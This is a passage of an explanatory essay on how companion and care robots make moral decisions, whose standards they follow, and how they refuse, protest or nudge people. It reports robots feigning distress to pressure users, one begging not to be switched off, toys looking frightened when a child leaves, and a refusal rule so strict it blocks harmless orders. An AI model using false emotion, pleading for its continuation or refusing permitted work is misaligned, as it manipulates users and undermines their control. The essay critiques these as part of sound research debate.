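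Reichert and colleagues tested the system in simulation with ten fictional users. They worked out by hand who should win in each of the 45 possible pairs, with either person interrupting, and the robot's answer matched theirs in all 90 cases. A decision took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, most of it spent starting up the software for the second user. These results show that the program applies its rule correctly, but not that a real Bob would accept the result or that people's rankings in an app reflect what they want when they are tired and lost. The designers plan user studies to find out.

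The robot also never tells one user about the other's circumstances, and it deletes a person's data when the negotiation or the service ends. These protections make it difficult to explain a decision to the person who lost. If Bob asks why he has to wait, an honest answer would reveal something about Alice.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how much of the decision a designer can inspect before the robot goes on sale.

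| Method | Predictability | New situations | Explaining a choice | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing duties | The same scores always give the same choice | Covers only the duties and actions it was given | Names the condition that decided the matter and the cases behind it | Go through every combination of scores with ethicists |
| Simulating consequences | As good as the simulation's predictions | Covers whatever the simulation can represent | Can show the outcome it predicted for each action | Check the decision process by computer, then run trials with robots |
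| Written rules | The choice can depend on wording and on the model | Covers almost anything that words or pictures can describe | Cites a rule and gives a reason | Use benchmarks and deliberate attacks |
| Negotiation | The same rankings and circumstances gave the same result | Covers only the circumstances its designers listed | Can show the rankings, if privacy allows | Compare with answers worked out by hand, then ask users |

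An ethics committee could review all 18 of MedEthEx's cases in an afternoon and know exactly what it was approving, which nobody can do for a language model. But MedEthEx doesn't cover a patient who hides his tablets in a plant pot or says he'll take them when his daughter rings, while a language model will at least produce a reasonable suggestion. A method that covers only a few listed situations cannot be the whole solution for a companion robot that talks all day.

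The Andersons' system also differs from a language model in how it explains its choices. When it names the condition that made trying again preferable, that condition determined the choice, and the system can trace it back to a case such as the patient who denied his cancer. When a language model cites a rule, it generates a plausible explanation, but the rule may or may not have determined its answer. A tester can find out by removing the rule and asking again.

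Designers can combine methods. A language model could talk to the man about his tablets and estimate the three scores, and a fixed rule like the Andersons' could then decide whether to remind him, wait or call the nurse. The committee could still inspect the rule. The uncertainty would move to the scores, where it might do just as much damage. If the model mistook a joke for confusion, it would lower the man's autonomy score by one point, and the robot would call the nurse. To measure this before selling the robot, a manufacturer could give the model the same refusal in a hundred wordings, some polite, some rude and some joking, and count how often the decision changes.

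## Whose moral standards a robot should follow

A manufacturer can test how reliably a robot applies a moral rule, but the test does not show whether the rule is good or who was entitled to choose it. Some critics would avoid both questions by barring robots from making moral decisions.

### Whether robots should make moral decisions

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in detail against building "artificial moral agents", meaning robots that reason about moral questions beyond safety without a person's input at the time. They argue that a machine can work in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. Corti, for example, is software that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether a heart attack is likely. Lives may depend on it, but the human operator decides what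 to do. A therapy dog in a care home could also hurt someone, and its trainers make it safe without expecting it to reason about ethics. If the worry is harm, engineers can add a guard or a sensor, or limit where people use the machine, as they do for lawnmowers and lift doors.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that anyone can say what a moral robot ought to do. Suppose an old man asks his robot at home for a fourth glass of wine. Bringing it may contribute to his poor health, but refusing overrides an adult's choice. The robot's makers would need a standard of moral truth to claim that it judges such things better than people do, and every account of how to find one faces serious objections. Even a robot with excellent judgement might do harm, because people who hand over their moral decisions get less practice at making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins therefore want a moratorium on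 selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, though academics could still study them.

Sharkey and Sharkey also worry about letting robots that only seem to understand make moral decisions. An education authority short of staff might put such a robot in charge of a class, where it would have to decide what counts as bad behaviour and whether a child is ready to learn something. Sharkey and Sharkey would treat robots somewhat like medicines and prohibit sensitive uses, such as the care of young children, until the manufacturer produces convincing evidence of benefit. Language models make the worry about apparent understanding more pressing, because a robot that can give a fluent reason for its decision appears to understand the decision.

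The most direct reply comes from Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A merely safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not try to rescue anyone either.
- Two people's safety conflicts, as when a robot triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
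- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot built only for safety would try to make a patient take his medicine every time, whatever his reasons for refusing.

A robot can sometimes leave a moral choice to a person. If there is no one to ask, or no time to ask them, its programming determines what it does.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), collects replies from people who work on or write about moral machines. The philosopher Fabio Fossa argues there that if a task requires moral judgement from a person, automating it hands that judgement to the machine. Corti is not a counterexample, because it only advises. Designers could make a robot freeze whenever a moral question comes up, but Fossa expects that few people would want one. Freezing is also a choice with consequences, since a patient gets no reminder while the robot waits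 for instructions.

Winfield, despite his own work on ethical robots, partly agrees with the critics. He denies that robots with explicit moral reasoning are inevitable, doubts that it is wise to use them outside the laboratory, and wants the public consulted before anyone does. Adam Poulsen would let a care robot make some moral decisions, but only in situations its designers have set out, and with safety always coming first. His example is a powered wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control when she is about to hit something.

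The critics are right that better engineering or a call to a nurse would remove many of these dilemmas. But their moratorium covers robots that are said to reason about ethics. The Miko 3 is not described that way, yet it still responds in some way whenever a child wants to leave. Companion robots already make small moral choices, usually without anyone having decided whose standards they should follow.

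### Whether people judge robots as they judge humans

Experiments on blame suggest that people do not expect a robot to follow quite the same norms as a person in its place. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read about a human or a robot that could save four people by sacrificing one. They expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human. They also blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, and the robot more for doing nothing than for acting.

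In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three further experiments that tested whether a robot's appearance matters. In the first, 633 people read about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners aboard. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", could switch the train to a side rail, where it would kill one miner. Drawings showed the robot as either mechanical or humanoid. Participants learned what the repairman or robot had done, then rated his or its blame on a slider from none to the most possible. In the third experiment, with 423 people, the repairman or robot could instead slow the train by dropping a heavy cart onto the tracks.

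| Average blame | For acting | For doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human, first experiment | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| Mechanical robot, first experiment | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Human, third experiment (with picture) | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Mechanical robot, third experiment (with picture) | 33.6 | 38.7 |

Participants blamed the humanoid robot in a pattern similar to the human's. In the first experiment, they blamed the humanoid robot about 10 points less for doing nothing than for acting. Malle and Scheutz tentatively conclude that people find it more acceptable for a robot to sacrifice one person for the good of many, but only if the robot looks mechanical.

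The evidence for this is fragile. The second experiment, the largest with 941 participants, failed to reproduce the difference. In the first, the difference between the two robots was small enough to be due to chance, and the contrast between human and robot disappeared when participants read that the train was being directed "toward the single miner". In each experiment, between 23% and 36% of participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine. The most consistent finding is that participants blamed people much more for acting than for standing by. Blame for the mechanical robot usually depended much less on whether it acted.

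Later work supports part of the pattern. Komatsu and colleagues found in 2021 that Japanese participants, too, judged a robot more negatively than a human for failing to act. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports more than 80 experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions.

However, people judge a robot's rescue decisions by who was to blame for the accident as well as by how many lives are saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who were to blame for the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern.

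A manufacturer can learn from such results how customers may react, but they are a poor basis for a moral standard because a change of wording or a drawing can shift them. If people excuse a robot for killing a miner because they picture it as a cold calculating machine, their judgment is better evidence of how they picture robots than of what the robot should do.

### Everyday conflicts instead of runaway trains

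Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz both worked on the 2015 experiments, but in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas* they argue for a different focus. They object that much research pairs one person with one robot for a single short task, while public debate tends toward dramatic cases such as robot takeovers. They expect the important moral problems to come from ordinary contact that continues for months and involves several people's interests, and they offer three scenarios.

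In the first example, a family's robot plays its maker's jingle when someone gives it a high five. A child makes a mistake in a clapping game and pushes the robot, and a parent angrily pulls the child away. The robot detects the child's distress, shows a game on its screen and invites the child to sit in its warm lap. It may be comforting the child or getting between the child and the parent while advertising a brand.

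Another robot works in a centre for older people, where one resident's mood has improved since they began confiding in it. Staff rely on the robot to report signs of physical distress. The resident has been bringing in sugary food against doctors' advice and the family's wishes. One evening the resident asks the robot to stay late and discuss a health problem in confidence, because they feel only the robot will listen.

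The last scenario is a flood rescue. The robot has information that contradicts its human teammates' reports and must decide how strongly to argue its case to a leader with formal authority.

None of these cases offers two clearly defined options with known results. The robot in the centre cannot predict what the resident will tell it. Arnold and Scheutz ask whether such a robot works for the person talking to it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the wider community. They expect that often no one group's interests will take complete priority. Good rapport is also the wrong measure of success, since the robot may serve the resident better by disappointing them.

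Arnold and Scheutz would study these situations for much longer than a laboratory visit, and observe how people treat the robot and how they treat each other afterwards. They accept that researchers may not experiment on vulnerable residents, so they suggest creating situations in which other volunteers feel moved to tell a robot something they would not want to share with others.

Their argument about priorities is convincing because a care robot will hear many secrets and probably never encounter a runaway train. But they propose research and do not report any results. Forced choices are also useful as tests because they reveal priorities that friendly conversation can hide. Some forced choices are ordinary, such as when two residents call at once and the robot has to go to one of them first.

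### When two people need help at once

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) tested how language models make such choices, using nine scenarios based on reviews of what social robots do. In each scenario, either side would suffer if the robot made it wait.

| Setting | Many or few | Young or old | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
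| Care | Three distressed residents with dementia, or one | A child, or a grandparent | A chief executive in rehabilitation, or a homeless patient |
| Education | Five failing students, or two | A younger student who needs a respirator, or an older one | A science champion, or an ordinary student |
| Services | Three wheelchair users in a hotel evacuation, or one | A young jobless adult applying for welfare, or an older adult with chronic needs | A celebrity rebooking a ticket, or an ordinary traveller |

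Four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite) made each choice in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. Ng and Kasneci used four prompt styles and repeated every combination 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

They compared the answers with data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. On balance, people in all four countries favoured sparing larger groups, the young and those of higher status, but to different degrees. On a scale from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest, the United States scores 0.68 for sparing the larger group and Japan scores 0. A model that reflected this difference would choose the larger group more often for American users than for Japanese ones.

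The main measure, Kendall's tau, looks only at the order of the countries. Four countries make six pairs, and for each test the calculation is:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 6

A model that gets all six pairs right scores 1, and one that reverses them all scores −1. A model that answers identically for every country scores 0, because all six pairs are ties.

The overall score was 0.086, so the models hardly tracked the cultural differences. Mistral Large scored highest at 0.315, followed by Gemini at 0.069, GPT-4o at 0.009 and DeepSeek R1 at −0.051. In the choices between many and few, nearly half of the results were identical for all four countries, as were 83% of GPT-4o's. Ng and Kasneci also found that 31% to 32% of the English and Spanish results matched the benchmark well in both order and direction, compared with 17% to 19% of the Chinese and Japanese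 ones.

The strangest variation was in the choices about social status. For American users, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini about 90%. GPT-4o usually chose the homeless patient over the chief executive but nearly always chose the celebrity over the ordinary traveller.

Telling a model which country it was in did not improve the overall score, and asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. Adding examples of local tendencies raised it to 0.319, but some of that improvement may come from the examples hinting at the answers, since they described the same tendencies that the benchmark measures. Even with these examples, the models became worse at tracking differences in choices between many and few.

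The results are limited because the tests used only text, with one scenario for each combination of setting and choice. The benchmark dates from 2016 and 2017 and concerns fatal car crashes, so its preferences may not apply to a queue for a ticket machine. The models are also old by now, so their scores are weak evidence about the robots of late 2026.

A good score may also not be desirable. The audit measures how strongly a model prefers the larger group by how often it picks that group. But people who mildly prefer helping the young first do not necessarily want a robot that helps the child seven times out of ten and the grandparent the other three. They may want a fixed rule, or a robot that considers who is more frightened. And a robot that matched Mexico's relatively strong preference for people of higher status would leave the homeless patient waiting and still be culturally accurate.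 Ng and Kasneci do not recommend this. They present the preferences as a description and want deployers to consult communities and respect limits based on rights.

The disagreement between models matters whatever the right answer is, because a care home that switched suppliers could reverse who gets help first without anyone deciding to.

### The owner, the role or the public

Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a robot's ethical settings. If the model that the manufacturer happened to buy should not determine these settings, the main alternative sources are the robot's owner, its professional role, and public rules. A hypothetical case, similar to Arnold and Scheutz's example of a confiding resident, shows how these differ.

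An old woman who lives alone slips in her bathroom. She gets up, says she is unhurt and asks her care robot not to tell her family, because she fears her daughter will want to move her into a care home. The daughter bought the robot, and a nurse visits twice a week.

Suppose a woman falls at home and wants her care robot to keep this from her daughter, who bought it. If the robot follows its owner's standards, it tells the daughter. If the woman had bought it herself, it would keep the secret, perhaps even from the nurse and even after a fourth fall in a month. Who paid for the robot is a strange basis for deciding who may know about the woman's health. Poulsen's approach is better because it fits a care robot's behaviour to the patient's values, whoever paid. Poulsen and colleagues cite his earlier study with 102 participants, which found such a robot acceptable and usable. But the woman's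 values may conflict. She wants privacy, but she also wants to keep living at home, and an untreated cause of falling could make that impossible.

The standard of a professional role gives a more precise answer. A visiting nurse would normally keep a competent patient's health information from relatives if the patient asked, but would record the fall so that colleagues could look for a cause. A robot that followed this example would tell the nurse but not the daughter. This respects the woman's request, which mentioned only her family.

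It is hard to say which role the robot has. The woman may think of it as a friend, who would keep secrets that a nurse would have to write down. Arnold and Scheutz think the boundaries that professional carers observe offer some guidance, but point out that a robot has no personal life to keep separate from its work. It can also watch people unseen and pass on what it learns over a network. A nurse who visits twice a week misses most of what happens in the house, whereas a robot may miss very little. A duty to record every fall therefore takes away more privacy when a robot carries it out.

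Public rules would give every patient the same protection, whatever she paid and whichever language model her robot uses. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues' replies, argues that where moral views conflict, the law must constrain how robots are programmed. Such rules suit clear cases. They could require a robot to call for help when someone does not respond after a fall, and forbid it to send health information to relatives without the patient's consent. They suit the rest of the case less well. A rule that robots must report every fall to the family would require the same report for a stumble as for a broken hip, and people would soon shut the robot out of the bathroom.

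| Who sets the standard | Does the daughter learn of the fall? | Does the nurse? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Yes, because she bought the robot | Only if the daughter wants it | Payment decides who controls the patient's information |
| The professional role | Not without the patient's consent | Yes | The robot's role may be unclear |
| Public rules | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | One rule must cover very different falls |

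The three standards work better together than separately if public rules set the limits and the professional role supplies the usual response within them. The patient, rather than the buyer, could then adjust whatever the rules and role leave open. For example, she might agree in advance that her daughter will hear about a second fall in the same month. Poulsen's wheelchair has a similar order of priority, letting the user steer until safety requires otherwise.

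This arrangement is fair only if the woman knows about it before she confides in the robot. If she learns after her fall that the nurse hears everything, she has reason to feel betrayed. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot should state the limits of its confidentiality, even if that disappoints the person.

If the woman has dementia, the robot should leave it to the nurse to judge whether she understands what she is asking. The nurse can also decide whether to talk to the woman about telling her daughter. This partly meets van Wynsberghe and Robbins's demand, because a person keeps the moral role. But if the woman had asked the robot to tell nobody, the robot would have had to either override her wish or leave the nurse without the information she needs to prevent the next fall.

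## Robots that refuse, object or urge better behaviour

A robot that objects to an order, or urges its owner to behave better, is making a moral choice and influencing a person at the same time. For example, a care robot that acts on moral judgements may have to refuse if a woman falls and orders it to tell nobody. The refusal puts pressure on her, because she must then argue with the robot, give in or switch it off.

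### The checks before a robot obeys

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, propose five conditions that an order should meet before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: the robot knows how to do what the person wants.
2. Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
3. Priority and timing: it can do it now, given its other goals.
4. Role: its social role obliges it to do this for this person.
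5. Permission: doing it would not break a moral or social rule.

Few people would object to a robot that refuses because it lacks the knowledge or strength, but checks on role and permission are more contentious. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) defend these checks with examples of robots that lack them. One robot follows a stranger down the street because he asked it to. Another rips a board off a neighbour's fence because the builder it works for wants one more plank for the floor. They also argue that a refusal usually begins a conversation in which people and robots can clear up misunderstandings.

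Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks with a Nao robot at the edge of a surface. When a person ordered it to walk forward, the robot at first had no grounds to refuse, since it had a routine for walking and the person had authority over it. But that routine switched on its sonar sensors, which detected no surface ahead. The robot stopped, stored that fact and said it could not walk forward because there was no support.

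When the person repeated the order, the robot did not start walking. The stored fact now triggered a rule that moving forward a metre could harm the robot, so the order failed the permission check and the robot replied that moving was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The rule allows exceptions, and the robot treated the promise as one, so it walked forward at the next order.

In this software, the robot takes on a goal if its role obliges it to and nothing permits it to refuse. It may refuse any unsafe action, meaning one that could possibly harm anyone, including the robot. Suppose the man who skips his tablets orders such a robot not to report him. The robot knows how to keep quiet and is able to, but it might refuse because of his role, since the software can reserve some orders for an administrator, who could be his doctor. Even if he is allowed to give the order, the robot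 refuses because its silence could possibly harm him. The word "possibly" makes this rule very strict. A missed vitamin pill would lead to the same refusal as a missed heart drug, whereas the Andersons' method would weigh the harm against the man's autonomy.

The exception has the opposite fault, because the robot cannot know whether the person will keep the promise. This is tolerable when only a robot can fall, but a robot that drops its objection whenever somebody says "it's fine" would be easy to misuse against other people. Briggs and Scheutz present the work as a proof of concept, and wrote the robot's explanations by hand for each kind of failure.

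### Protest and distress

A robot can also object and then obey. Briggs and colleagues recount an earlier experiment by Briggs and Scheutz in which participants told a Nao robot to knock over towers of coloured drink cans. The robot was finishing the red tower when participants first met it. It knocked down the other towers without complaint but protested when ordered to destroy the red one. If participants insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed distress. It gave in after three repeated requests. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout.

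When the robot protested, nearly all the participants who had not left the red tower until last sent the robot to another tower. Those who returned to the red tower usually tried again, but roughly a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot stopped refusing.

The effect did not depend on whether the protesting robot had built the tower. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) found no significant difference between a small humanoid and a robot that did not look human. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz report in *When Robots Object* that the protest did not need to be spoken either.

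Briggs and colleagues take these results as encouraging evidence that people will listen to a robot that refuses. But nobody would have been harmed if the red tower had fallen, and the participants may have given way out of pity or politeness, or because they assumed the robot had a good reason. The robot that begged people not to switch it off had a similar influence without any moral case. If a protest works equally well whether or not the robot is right, it is as useful to a company that wants to keep customers playing as to one that wants to prevent a theft.

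### A question that weakens a norm

A robot may influence people's moral views even when its designers only meant it to ask for information. A robot asked for "the cup" when there are two can sensibly ask which one. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, point out that robot software usually produces such questions as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any moral check. A robot ordered to punch Sean may therefore ask which Sean. The question implies that it is willing to punch one of them, even if it would refuse to punch either.

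They tested the effect on 58 American adults, who watched videos online. In the first video, a Pepper robot told a man that an experiment had been running all night on a laboratory computer. Participants then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the two computers in the room, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it. Before the second video, they considered knocking over a computer clearly wrong, rating it about 2 on average on a scale from 1 (impermissible) to 7 (permissible).

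The second video lasted ten seconds. The man asked Pepper either to inspect or to knock over "the computer", and Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the right. Half the participants saw each version, and everyone then answered the two questions again.

Compared with the first group, those who had seen the exchange about knocking it over shifted towards "permissible" by about one standard deviation on both questions, a large effect. The data were more than 300 times as likely if the exchange had an effect as if it had none, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Earlier experiments with written dialogues had given similar results.

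The robot's question may not have caused the change, because the two groups also heard different orders from the man. Jackson and Williams acknowledge that his order alone could have made the damage seem more acceptable. Another group that heard the order followed by silence or a refusal would help to separate the two effects. Participants may also have changed their minds about the facts, by concluding that the computers were unimportant. Nobody measured how long the shift lasted or whether it affected what people did.

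The remedy takes little enough effort to be worth adopting anyway. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a robot that checks whether each possible meaning of an ambiguous order is morally acceptable before it decides how to respond. If none is, the robot has no reason to ask which one the person intended. A robot that runs on a language model may have no separate component for asking questions that could be repaired, but its manufacturer can still give it a hundred orders that are both vague and harmful and count how often it asks for details.

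### How strongly to refuse

When a robot refuses a request on moral grounds, it implies that the person should not have asked. In politeness theory, this threatens the person's "face", the public self-image they want to protect. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, proposed that a robot's refusal should threaten face in proportion to how wrong the request was.

In one study, 58 American adults watched videos in which the robot Pepper taught two students the game Battleship. One student left to take a phone call, and the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet. Pepper responded with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or rebuked the student by saying the request was wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations and rated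 them on scales from 0 to 100.

Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint, and liked the robot less after it. They tended to find the mild question too soft for the request about the wallet, but the evidence for this was weak (a Bayes factor below 3), and they did not like the robot less after the question. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should choose the milder response. Neither response changed how permissible participants thought it was to comply with the request, perhaps because neither suggested that Pepper might comply.

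This is good advice for a robot that cannot be sure it has understood. The student might have had permission to borrow money for a pizza, and a question gives him the chance to say so. Briggs and colleagues add that a robot should consider whether the person knew the request was wrong. They also distinguish between a robot saying that it would be bad to comply and saying that the person is bad for asking. The robot's popularity is a poor measure of how well it refuses, because a company could raise the score by never letting its robot criticise a paying customer.

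The reasons a robot gives for refusing matter, as well as its tone. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked 97 Americans what a robot should say when an order is both wrong and difficult. In their videos, someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant chose between four replies three times.

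| Reply | Times chosen (of 291) |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot might fail | 126 |
| The robot cannot do it, with no reason | 20 |
| The robot might fail | 13 |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason, and neither the contents of the cup nor the difficulty of the task made a difference. Some participants thought that mentioning the robot's poor aim would discourage further requests. Others felt that it weakened the moral point, and it does imply that a robot with better aim might throw the coffee. Participants already knew the robot's abilities, so the practical information may be more useful to an owner who does not.

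### Nudges towards fairness

A refusal only keeps the robot from taking part in something. Borenstein and Arkin (2015), in *Robotic Nudges*, consider a more ambitious role, in which a companion robot encourages its owner to treat other people more justly. The robot might smile when a child shares her toys, look disappointed when she does not, and encourage her to play with children she hardly knows. For an adult, it could look for free time in her calendar and suggest teaching in a literacy campaign, or remind her about an emergency appeal.

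They define "more justly" using two principles from the American philosopher John Rawls. The first is that everyone should have as much basic freedom as possible while everyone else has the same. The second is that inequalities of wealth or authority are fair only if they benefit everyone, especially the people who are worst off.

Rawls wrote his principles for the arrangement of a society, and they are hard to turn into instructions for a robot that watches children play. Suppose a girl has ten toy cars and her visitor has none. If she keeps them all for herself, the inequality doesn't benefit him, so the robot should encourage her to share. But if she is keeping them for ten minutes to set up a race for both of them, he benefits too, and a robot that showed disapproval would be misapplying the principle. Borenstein and Arkin use Rawls mainly as an illustration and accept that designers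 could choose another theory.

They describe three levels of user control:

- With "opt in", the robot nudges only in ways that the user has deliberately selected. This respects the user's autonomy best, but many people who might welcome a nudge will never change the settings.
- With "opt out", the robot nudges until the user stops it. Most people keep whatever setting they start with, so more of them would receive the nudges, but some may feel that the technology is controlling them.
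- With "no way out", users cannot turn the nudges off except by not using the robot. Borenstein and Arkin compare this to speed limiters in some cars, which restrict drivers for the good of others.

Some devices without a robot body already let users opt in to modest encouragement to behave better. Amazon and Google responded to worries about children barking commands by offering optional features that encourage "please" and "thank you", according to BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*.

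One objection is that manipulating rational adults, even for a good cause, fails to respect them. Paternalism is meant to benefit the person whose choice it overrides, and people often accept a weak form of it, which prevents a choice that someone would not have made with better information. A robot that steers its owner towards charity is meant to benefit other people, so it needs a different justification. Borenstein and Arkin imagine a robot that taps a working parent on the shoulder because her child has been watching television alone for a long time. The child may benefit, but the parent may feel accused of being a bad mother. Attempts to improve someone's character can also seem like tampering with who that person is.

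People also disagree about justice. Followers of Robert Nozick, one of Rawls's critics, hold that people may keep what they have fairly acquired, so they could reasonably object to a robot that teaches their daughter otherwise. Anyone who can make robots nudge people towards charity can also use them to promote a political candidate. Borenstein and Arkin raise these problems without settling whether such robots are acceptable, but they reject governments forcing people to use them.

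The robot's disappointed face would probably sway children, since a robot's sad reactions did in the necklace experiment. But a child who shares because the robot looks sad may be learning to please the robot, and might stop sharing when it is switched off. The robot could instead say, "Sam hasn't had a turn yet", which directs the child's attention to a real boy's feelings.

### Robots that challenge prejudice

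People apply their stereotypes about other people to robots, and designers can take advantage of this. If patients associate medical expertise with men, a male voice may make a medical robot seem more competent. Fossa (2022), in *Social Robotics as Moral Education?*, calls this "bias alignment". He sees nothing wrong with some cases, such as a robot with feminine features at the reception of a gynaecological clinic. But the male-voiced medical robot confirms a prejudice that harms women doctors.

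Designers could do the opposite and give the medical robot a female voice, or avoid feminine features in a robot secretary. Users might then notice and question their own expectations. The proposal assumes that what people learn from robots carries over to how they treat each other. Fossa thinks this is reasonable, because stereotypes already carry over from people to robots, but he acknowledges that others disagree. He offers no experiment in which such a robot reduced prejudice. Users may also reject a machine that does not match their expectations.

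Fossa's main doubts are about who decides what a robot should promote, what they choose and how they carry it out. Laws and human rights declarations plainly condemn some kinds of discrimination, but people dispute many other cases, and a robot that promotes one side of a dispute could become a tool of propaganda. He would not leave the choice to robot companies. He also suggests that designers make the robot's efforts to influence users transparent and not too intrusive, so that users take part knowingly.

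These concerns are reasonable, but they apply to bias alignment too. A talking robot needs a voice, and a company that picks the one its customers expect is also making a choice that may affect their beliefs. A medical robot with a female voice puts very little pressure on anybody compared with a robot that frowns or pleads. Its advice would be the same in a male voice, and patients remain free to think what they like.

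### Robots that act hurt

Delivery robots and other machines in public places cannot choose whom they meet, and some people kick them or block their way. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* recounts how someone left hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, decapitated in the streets of Philadelphia after only about 300 miles of a road trip. A robot can avoid some of this abuse by running away, but then it stops doing its job. Appearing to be in pain might protect it better.

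Research at Radboud University in the Netherlands suggests that robots could discourage mistreatment by making pitiful sounds. Most participants had no problem shaking a silent robot, but when it made such sounds they chose to do a boring task instead, according to International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds*. The researcher, Wieringa, also warned that companies could exploit this sympathy for profit and called for regulation. heise online's *Study* lists whining sounds, sad eyes and trembling arms as the means of evoking sympathy.

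IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* describes a Yale study in which bystander robots looked sad when somebody mistreated another robot. The researchers expected this to make participants feel more empathy and step in. *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* explores furious, quiet and scolding forms of anger in response to people who obstruct a robot. Viewers of online videos recognised all three as anger.

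The case for simulated pain is that it prevents real damage and might discourage cruelty in general. The second benefit is uncertain. BBC Science Focus notes that people's capacity for empathy may be linked to how they feel about a robot, but that this link does not show whether beating up robots makes anyone more violent.

The case against robots expressing pain is that the pain is false and the person who hears it may have a legitimate complaint about the robot. ISPR's *MASA presence* (2026) reports that delivery robots have blocked wheelchairs and that cars sometimes have to swerve around the robots. A wheelchair user who pushes one aside has done nothing cruel, but a whimper would make her feel guilty for needing the pavement. In the same article, Bryson warns that people think of these robots as friends, when they are really the cameras and microphones of corporations. *To Smile or Not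 to Smile*, which examines how the public sees delivery robots, concludes that expressiveness can increase trust and acceptance but cannot replace transparency.

A delivery robot could say, "I'm carrying someone's lunch. Please let me past." This would appeal to the interests of a real customer. It might work less well than whimpering, which an experiment could test by adding this robot to the comparison between a silent robot and a whimpering one.

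### Allowing moral pressure without allowing manipulation

Designers need a guideline that allows a robot to object to theft but not to look frightened when a child wants to leave. IEEE's unfinished standard on nudging, P7008, needs to make the same distinction. Four possible tests are whether the influence is open, whether the person agreed to it, who benefits, and how easily the person can refuse. The answers below are judgements about the cases, not findings from the studies.

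| Case | Open? | Agreed to? | Who benefits? | Easy to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot declines to look in a wallet and says why | Yes | No | The wallet's owner | The student cannot make it comply |
| Nao shows distress about its tower | No, the distress is false | No | Nobody | Yes, by insisting |
| Robot looks sad when a child keeps her toys | No, if she thinks it is really sad | Perhaps by a parent | The other child | Hard for a young child |
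| Robot suggests a charity after its owner selected this option | Yes | Yes | Strangers | Yes |
| Medical robot has a female voice to challenge prejudice | Only if the hospital explains it | Usually not | Women doctors | Yes, patients can ignore it |
| Delivery robot whimpers when pushed | No | No | The company and its customer | Hard for someone whose path it blocks |
| Toy looks frightened when a child leaves | No | No | The manufacturer | Hard for a young child |

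Openness is the most useful test because it separates a truthful refusal from any display of false feeling, but it is not sufficient. A robot could honestly announce that it will ask its owner for a donation every ten minutes until the owner pays, and few people would accept that.

Requiring consent works when an owner chooses to receive reminders about charity, but not in the wallet case. The student did not agree to a lecture, yet the robot does not need his permission to refuse to take part in a theft. Passers-by cannot agree in advance to anything a delivery robot does.

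Who benefits from a robot's pressure does not settle whether the pressure is acceptable. A toy that looks frightened serves its maker and a robot that encourages sharing serves a child, but a good purpose does not excuse every method, as the lie to the man about his tablets shows. Companies can also usually point to somebody who benefits. The question is more useful as a warning sign, with closer scrutiny for pressure that makes money for the maker.

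Ease of refusal matters much more when a robot asks a person to do something than when a person asks the robot. The student can still open the wallet himself, and a robot that gave way after three requests would protect nobody. The woman who wants her fall kept secret is a harder case, because a robot that reports it is acting against her wishes, not just declining to help. It needs the kind of advance agreement or public rule that would justify a nurse in doing the same.

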